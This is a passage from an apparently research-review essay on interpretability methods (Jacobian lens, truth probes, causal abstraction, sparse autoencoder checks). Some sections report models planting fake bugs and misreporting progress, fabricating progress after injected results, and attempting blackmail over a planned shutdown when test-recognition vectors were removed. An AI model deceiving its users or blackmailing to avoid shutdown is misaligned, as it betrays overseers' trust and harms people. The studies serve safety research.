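Models also form internal representations of words that they will write later. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhymes before it starts the second line of a couplet. The Jacobian lens showed the same kind of planning in Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" as the model started the second line. When the researchers swapped the representation of "fight" for that of "light," the line ended in "morning light."

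The change from "coming" to "morning" is the most informative part, because the model writes that word before the planned ending. The ending affected the choice of a word that didn't have to rhyme with anything.

Unlike SPIDER, "fight" is an intermediate that the model goes on to write. The plan also has to specify the word and not just its meaning, since "battle" would fit the soldier equally well but doesn't rhyme with "night". This is evidence that a word the model plans to write can guide the words before it, which is weaker than showing that the model has a concept separate from any expression.

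### Unspoken concepts or potential speech?

SPIDER, 21 and "switch" could be concepts that the model uses in its reasoning but doesn't mention. Alternatively, they could be words the model might say, since the lens defines each vector by how much it promotes a single token.

The vectors aren't just early predictions of the next token. The researchers compared the Jacobian lens with the *tuned lens*, an older method that learns to predict the model's output from each layer. On a prompt whose middle step was Mars and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens predicted the next token less accurately than either the tuned lens or the logit lens, yet swaps along its vectors changed the answer more often. These results don't rule out that the "Mars" vector reflects a tendency to say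 "Mars" later.

A test inspired by research on human self-control gave results that are harder to explain if the vectors only represent words the model might say. Dehaene and colleagues describe a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The model was told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected naming, but made the model roughly five times as likely to fail when told to avoid the implied concept.

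The lens picked out this vector because it makes "France" more likely on average, yet removing it early made the model worse at avoiding "France". In this task, the early vector seems to encode which country to avoid. A defender of the potential-speech reading can reply that the definition concerns only the average effect, which can reverse in a particular context. But then the vector's role in the task, rather than its tendency to make the model say "France", explains most of what it does here.

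Nanda's explanation of why the lens works brings the two readings closer together. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves several facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before it has computed which one it will need. Many later parts of the network could use BASKETBALL, so it makes sense for them to share one direction for it. One of those uses is outputting the word "basketball", so a method that looks for whatever leads to that output can find the shared direction, even if the model also uses it for other things.

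On this account, the vectors approximate concepts, and researchers find them through their connection to words. This seems more plausible than the view that they are only suppressed words, given the avoidance test and the range of questions that a single swap can affect. But this evidence doesn't establish a difference in kind, because all these uses eventually affect text.

### Training what a model would say

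If reasoning and speech share a format, changing what a model would say about a situation should also change how it reasons in that situation, even when nobody asks for its thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with *counterfactual reflection training*. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for Claude. They trained it only on the text of these reflections, never on how to continue the tasks.

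The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. One benchmark contained 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, and the model had to summarise its progress. The other had 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user. A language model graded the answers from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (clearly deceptive). The researchers also repeated both tests after removing J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth" that training had made more prominent:

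| Model | Fake bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fake bugs, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. This is good evidence that learning to talk about honesty gave the model internal content that it used when it wasn't talking about honesty. The results on the other benchmark are less clear. Removing the vectors made the untrained model more deceptive too, and the trained model's lead fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must have come from something else, which could include J-space contents outside the chosen list of words.

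Nanda liked the technique but didn't see it as much evidence for the paper's main theory, because other theories of how language models work could also have motivated it. The experiment also can't distinguish concepts from potential speech. Because the two share a format, the same vector can contribute to both an honest decision and a sentence about honesty, so finding the vector doesn't show which role is more basic.

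The researchers suggest that the workspace's format is verbal because a language model can act only by producing tokens. This explanation can be tested on language models that also generate images, since their workspaces could develop a visual component. If that component contained intermediate results that no short description could capture, it would be hard to call them unspoken words.

### What the lens misses

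The lens is more trustworthy as a source of ideas than as a final test of them. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and sometimes show concepts the model isn't using. He also expects its errors to matter more when researchers intervene on the model's activations than when they only read them. Removing a vector that captures a concept imperfectly removes only part of the concept, and steering harder with it also amplifies the error. For the same reason, a failed swap is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

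*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that some readouts make no sense and that the researchers don't know why. They also can't predict which tasks need the J-space or explain how information gets into it. Even a clear readout doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the list doesn't indicate that the eight legs belong to the spider.

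The lens may also show only a fragment of a longer name, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". To partly address this, the researchers built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that led up to it, then adjusted the result to separate that word from the others. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". The template lens can handle longer names, but it still identifies a concept using activations from when the model is about to say it.

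Nanda's replication on Qwen gave a preliminary hint of what the lens misses because of this restriction. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). These tokens appeared in the lens at the ends of ambiguous lines, crossword clues and wordplay, and appeared less often when added text made the meaning clear. Steering against them made the model worse at working out the context, although the steering may also have disrupted the model in other ways. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent something similar, but the lens can't show it because those models have no single token for it.

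## Can a model know more than its answers and images show?

In most of the Jacobian lens experiments, the model held an unspoken concept before giving a correct answer. A model might also encode the right information and still answer wrongly, much as a person who can't recall a name may recognise it at once. Comparing what a model encodes with what it answers requires a measure of knowledge that works for both its activations and its outputs.

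### Facts the model recognises but doesn't write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. Given some way $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

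$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

$K$ measures external knowledge if $S$ uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge if $S$ can use activations. A model has hidden knowledge when its internal $K$ is higher than every external $K$ by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it never came up. They used three external scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the activation after the model had processed the question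 and a candidate answer.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
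| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Gekhman and colleagues call a score of 8 out of 8 perfect knowledge, but that term overstates the result. The probe gave every candidate a probability below one half, so if it had been used to classify each answer separately as right or wrong, it would have rejected them all.

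The internal score beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give that answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases could be luck. A random ranking of one correct answer and four wrong ones would put the correct answer on top one time in five, so the result is more convincing for questions with many candidates. But the probe can't simply have learned to recognise answers the model was likely to write. Its correct training examples were the model's own default answers, so a probe that tracked likelihood would have ranked the never-written answers near the bottom.

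The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the external scores were not. A classifier trained on the output probabilities might close some of the gap. The probe also reads an activation that the model computes after it has been given the candidate answer. So the experiment shows that Gemma can partly recognise "Volvo Buses" as the right answer, but not that it had VOLVO BUSES in its activations while it was writing "BMW". The lens evidence for SPIDER is stronger in this respect, because nobody gave the model "spider" as a candidate.

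*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) used probes to find where models encode whether an answer is correct. A strong signal appeared right after the prompt, faded as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact words of the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) traced the source of this signal by blocking information from the key words of the question and checking whether the probe's prediction changed. In 12 models, it found evidence of two routes, one that depends on the question and one that relies on the answer alone. The second route makes it less clear that these probes detect knowledge of a fact, because nobody can tell whether an answer such as "BMW" is correct without knowing the question.

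### What a truth probe might be reading

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a probe trained to detect truth may detect something that usually goes with it. The true statements in a training set also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and written like encyclopedia entries. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do as well on that set as a probe for truth. More varied examples help only up to a point, because researchers can use only statements they can label confidently. The probe would be most useful for statements whose truth nobody knows, and those can't go into the training set.

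To test this, they rebuilt an existing truth probe on LLaMA 30B. When they trained it on several topics and tested it on scientific facts, it was right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

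A score below 50% means that the probe found something that tends to reverse under negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed an explanation, in which an activation is roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\tau$ is $1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ represents truth in general, and $t_P$ reverses under negation. With made-up values $\mu = (0,0)$, $t_G = (1,0)$ and $t_P = (0,2)$, true affirmative statements lie at $(1,2)$ and false ones at $(-1,-2)$. A probe trained only on these learns the direction $(1,2)$. It gives a true negated statement, which lies at $(1,-2)$, a score of $1 - 4 = -3$ and so classifies it as false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn $(1,0)$ instead. A classifier trained this way distinguished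 simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

This largely answers the problem with negation, but not the general argument. Nor is it enough to drop the labels and look for logical consistency, as Burns and colleagues had proposed. Their method trains a probe $p$ on statements $x^+$ and their negations $x^-$ by minimising the average of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

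The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes them towards 0 and 1. A probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it gets a perfect loss without tracking truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes often did almost exactly this, with accuracies between 50% and 57%. The property "true and commonly believed" also passes the test, since the probabilities of any claim and its denial add up to 1.

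*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether probes detect lies or only properties that accompany them. The researchers had models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An ordinary assistant gives true answers and the characters give false ones, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the character. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character description.

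Another test set truth against obedience. The model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the chance that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B:

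| What the probe learned from | Separate contexts | Same character | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored the obedient wrong answer above the correct one, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. The new probe, in the last row, was trained partly on questions where the instructions called for the wrong answer, which broke the usual link between truth and obedience. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its score of 0.976 is good evidence because its training included none of the characters. When a model plays a flat-earther, its activations still seem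 to distinguish what the ordinary assistant would call true from what the character says.

Other properties probably still distort these probes' results. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all the tests designed to expose accompanying properties, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character description. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounders they haven't identified.

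The probes also do worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models and checked their beliefs in their written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did far worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did better, partly because the experiment had selected beliefs that showed up there. Asking the model isn't a reliable alternative either. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to report their own lies. On the table's scale, the models scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

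Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly might fail the use condition. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions contain information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't act on them. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) offers some evidence of use, because the directions it found appear to play a causal role when a model draws a conclusion from premises. But the same directions shifted when the researchers added irrelevant context, which a stable belief shouldn't do.

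### Recognising a test

A model can also hold unexpressed information about its own situation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored these results in its reply and reported progress that it had made up. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" as the model read the results, which suggests it recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it.

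In another experiment, the researchers tested whether recognition of this kind affects behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the vectors for 28 tokens of this second kind, such as "scenario" and "simulation", then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each:

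| | Normal model | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that it is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. But the 13 attempts suggest that recognising the test was one reason it had behaved well.

In his review, Neel Nanda raised a simpler explanation. Removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake" in its reasoning, and a model that has just written "this is clearly a test" may behave better because of that sentence. If so, the experiment affected the model's behavior by changing what it wrote first, and shows less about unspoken recognition.

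Nanda still expects some real effect, because the normal model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. About 52 of the 180 normal runs fall into this group. If silence about the test were enough to produce blackmail at the altered model's rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in those runs would be

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{13}{180}\right)^{52} \approx 0.02.$$

This calculation assumes that the silent runs were otherwise like the altered ones, which may be false if most of the silent runs came from a few of the six prompts. A better test would remove the vectors while the model reads the emails but not while it writes.

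### Scenes in noisy images

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and a caption. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the mixture contains 0.1 times the picture and about 0.995 times the noise, so a person sees only static. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end.

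Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's activations to read how far away each part of the scene was and which parts belonged to the main object. The model had learned from flat pictures and captions, with no explicit information about depth. The probes could read both properties in the early steps of generation, well before a person could make sense of the noisy image. When the researchers changed the activations to shift where the probe located the main object, the object tended to move in the finished picture, so the model was using this information.

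The noisy image may be the wrong thing to compare the activations with, though. At every step, the network also outputs an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise, and anyone can use it to calculate the finished picture that the network currently predicts:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

This prediction, $\hat x_0$, is usually blurred at first, but it can already show a large shape in front of a background. Depth that is invisible in $x_t$ might therefore be visible in $\hat x_0$. If so, the activations would hold only what the network was already putting into its output. A probe on the activations would show that they hold more only if it predicted the final scene better than an equally good depth estimator working from $\hat x_0$.

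Later work has recovered more than depth from the early steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi applied sparse autoencoders to a text-to-image model. They could predict the layout of the final scene surprisingly well from the features active during the first step. Interventions in the early steps changed the layout, those in the middle steps changed the style but not the layout, and those in the last steps affected only fine texture. This gives some support to independent control, since style could change after the layout was fixed. But style and layout are both visible properties of the picture, so the result doesn't separate a scene's meaning from its appearance.

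### Concepts that come before behaviour

An image model can also have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on artificial images of shapes that varied in properties such as colour and size. The training set left out one combination, so a model might see large red, large blue and small red shapes, but never small blue ones. For part of the training, the model failed to produce a small blue shape when prompted in the usual way, but could produce one if the researchers steered its activations or exaggerated the prompt's colour signal. The model had apparently learned to vary colour and size separately before it learned to do so in response to ordinary prompts.

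The main evidence here doesn't depend on a probe's label, because the model itself produced the right image. But the evidence comes from toy images, and the researchers only conjecture that large models behave the same way.

In language models, Wang and colleagues compared the timing of a concept's development with changes in behaviour during training. Concept Energy, the sensitivity measure from their probe experiments, uses the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss, which describes how small changes to an activation would affect that loss. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a concept's $k$ directions in a $d$-dimensional activation, the concept's share of the loss's sensitivity is

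$$\pi = \frac{\sum \|U^\top g\|^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}.$$

A random set of $k$ directions would have an average share of $k/d$, so the researchers calculate Concept Energy by taking $\log_2\!\big(\pi / (k/d)\big)$ and subtracting the same quantity for a control task with random labels. If the concept's share is four times the random level and the control's is twice that level, the Concept Energy is $2 - 1 = 1$.

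For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy first peaked around training step 357. The probe improved fastest around step 297, close enough to that peak that the researchers treat the two as simultaneous. The model's ability to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair improved fastest much later, around step 1,414. The researchers also compared the models' outputs with simple statistics of words and short word sequences. In all six cases, Concept Energy peaked before the outputs came closest to those statistics.

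This order is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers had no behavioural test for most of the 12 concepts. The order also depends on which moment counts as the energy event. The first energy peak usually came before the probe's steepest improvement, but the point when half the total energy had accumulated did so for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. The researchers also warn against using Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

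Concept Energy measures effects on next-token prediction, so it can't establish a difference in kind between holding a concept and tending to produce certain outputs. The other experiments don't establish one either. A model can have a tendency to produce an answer or image that its usual prompts never trigger, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The diffusion model could produce the small blue shape under the right conditions, so its hidden ability was still a tendency to produce an output.

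The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples are the hardest to explain this way, since the models had almost no tendency to write them. But in the Volvo example, when the researchers asked Gemma whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98. It gave "True" the same probability for "BMW Group", so this tendency doesn't explain why the probe ranked answers better. Still, the example shows that a model can strongly tend to endorse an answer it would almost never write. The probe would support a difference in kind only if it outperformed every way of questioning the model, including ones nobody has tried.

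## When is a located concept an artefact of the method?

To find a concept in a network, a researcher needs a rule for translating activations into concepts, such as a probe, a direction or a dictionary of features. With a complicated enough rule, the researcher can find almost any concept in almost any network, including concepts the network never uses.

Philosophers ran into this problem long before interpretability research. Suppose someone writes down the successive states of a rock as it warms in the sun, and pairs each state with a step of a chess program. Under this labelling, the rock runs the program. Putnam and Searle used arguments of this kind against simple accounts of when a physical system carries out a computation. Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts that correspond to parts of the program and affect one another as the program requires. Geiger, Harding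 and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that neural networks are a good place to test such ideas, because researchers can record and change almost anything inside them.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* makes Chalmers's requirement precise. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which the participant sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm records whether the first pair matches in a variable $B_1$ and whether the second pair matches in $B_2$, then compares the two.

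To say that a network $\mathcal L$ implements this algorithm $\mathcal H$, researchers need a map $\tau$ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. They also need a map $\omega$ that translates each intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

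for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Their values are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they hold $B_1$, which is whether the first pair matches. To test this, an experimenter copies both values from a run in which the first pair matches into a run in which it doesn't, and the network's answer should reverse. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

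Trained networks rarely have separate neurons for each variable. In earlier work on the same task, Geiger and other colleagues found no suitable set of neurons in a trained network, but they found the algorithm after rotating its activation space. Researchers therefore now train an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that gives each activation new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation.

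### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test means nothing if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Given five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The assumptions are fairly weak:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
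- At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof proceeds one layer at a time. Because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and write it into one coordinate, keeping the rest of the information in the spare coordinates. When an experimenter changes the variable, the inverse map selects an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the final activation.

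A made-up network with two neurons shows how this happens. It receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, copies them into its neurons and outputs the first. A researcher suspects that it uses a more roundabout algorithm, which first computes $v = a \text{ XOR } b$ (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they are the same) and then outputs $v \text{ XOR } b$. That always equals $a$, so the outputs can't refute the suspicion. The researcher tries the map $\phi(a, b) = (a \text{ XOR } b,\; b)$:

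| Neurons $(a, b)$ | Coordinates $(v, b)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Suppose the network is processing $(1, 0)$ and the researcher replaces $v$ with its value from $(1, 1)$, which is 0. The coordinates become $(0, 0)$, the inverse map converts them to neuron values $(0, 0)$, and the network outputs 0. The algorithm also predicts 0, since $0 \text{ XOR } 0 = 0$. Its prediction is correct for all 16 combinations of two inputs, so the accuracy is 100%, even though only the map computed XOR.

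Simpler methods don't produce this artefact. Directly swapping the first neuron gives the predicted output in only 8 of the 16 cases. A linear probe can't decode XOR from the neurons either, because no straight line separates the inputs where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the second mention of the names began with the same person as the first. The most flexible alignment map was a neural network with eight layers.

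The map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. An untrained transformer almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so the map can recover the order of the names from them and output an activation that makes the model produce the right name.

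On the task with two pairs, flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy on small untrained networks. In the trained network, the variables were easy to find with linear maps in the first layer and much harder to find in the third, so a researcher using linear maps would have concluded that the network represents these variables early on. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared because accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

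### Which maps should count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most interpretability research already does. This rules out the map in the XOR example and blocks the proof. The information a linear map can extract is also roughly what later parts of the network can easily use, because those parts start by multiplying activations by a matrix. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate as the model learned the task, while the eight-layer map was equally accurate before and after.

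Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't turn it into a principled argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may have learned part of the solution. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed a similar problem with probes, where a more powerful probe can memorise its labels. Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be, and the same question applies to alignment maps.

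Networks also may not encode everything linearly. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they represent numbers in a helix. In small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, Csordás and colleagues found that a vector's direction encoded a symbol and its size encoded the symbol's position. A linear subspace can have several dimensions and so can contain a circle, which means circles are not decisive counterexamples. Geiger and colleagues know of no case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable in a truly non-linear form, but most searches have used linear methods, which would probably miss one.

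In a different defence, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even when only a very complicated map connects the two, because the map gives an experimenter control over the network. But they argue that not every such match is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child compares relations between pairs, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. An algorithm that works only on the pictures used to find it explains little about her ability.

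Evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports this defence. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, evidently because it had learned something about the particular names it was trained on. Using linear methods, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating the variables a model uses can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

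Generalisation is a better standard than linearity because researchers can test it without first deciding how networks encode information. It is still incomplete, because nobody knows how different the new inputs need to be, and a flexible map trained on far more names might pass the same test. Geiger and colleagues mention that the flexible maps were hard to learn, but this seems to apply mainly to one algorithm, which copied the first item into a variable and for which accuracy stayed at about 50%. Other algorithms were easy to match, so researchers can't rely on spurious maps being hard to find.

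Flexible matching also makes it hard to say that a network has misrepresented something. Suppose a network follows the two-pair algorithm except on one input, where it treats different pictures as the same. Judged by that algorithm, the wrong answer is a misrepresentation. But a researcher could write a second algorithm that includes the exception, and it would match the network perfectly, so nothing would count as an error. To be able to identify errors, researchers sometimes have to prefer a simple description that fits slightly less well.

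The theorem does not undermine most of the evidence from patching and steering. Dumas and colleagues copied whole activations between translation prompts without using a trained map. The Jacobian lens uses linear directions that researchers estimate from ordinary text rather than adjust until a particular swap works. The most similar risk in those experiments is that researchers choose the layer, the strength and the examples after seeing what works.

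### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's features by whether they look meaningful, which creates a different problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and trained models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different input every time.

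For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features, based on text that activated them. To test a description, the researchers marked tokens in new text and had the language model judge, from the description alone, whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

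One explanation is that the text already has the kind of structure that autoencoders look for. Suppose the model's input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of properties of the text, most of them zero at any moment. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few properties are active. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks could also make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

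The random networks' features tended to be simpler, though. To measure this, the researchers calculated how a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share that falls on token $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A feature that responds only to "spider" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it tended to stay low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, but they can't support the claim of invariance because they don't respond to different expressions of the same meaning. High entropy isn't enough to support the claim either, since it also appeared in the noise control.

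Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something real in trained models. Earlier studies had found that autoencoders extracted more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and that description scores separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore be informative, and researchers should report it alongside the score. Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may partly reflect how good the judging model is at finding patterns, rather than the quality of the description, and the comparison doesn't remove this weakness.

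### Random autoencoders and random seeds

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the weights that determine when each feature becomes active stayed random, apart from a threshold. In a third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting values was at least 0.8. The researchers compared these with fully trained autoencoders, mainly on activations from Gemma-2-2B:

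| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the differences are small, good scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. This is true even of the score for editing, a kind of causal test that is supposed to be harder to pass by accident.

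The partly random autoencoders could still learn, however. In each of them, training adjusted whatever was not fixed. The limit of 0.8 also leaves more freedom than it may seem. If a unit vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, the part of it at right angles to that direction has length

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6.$$

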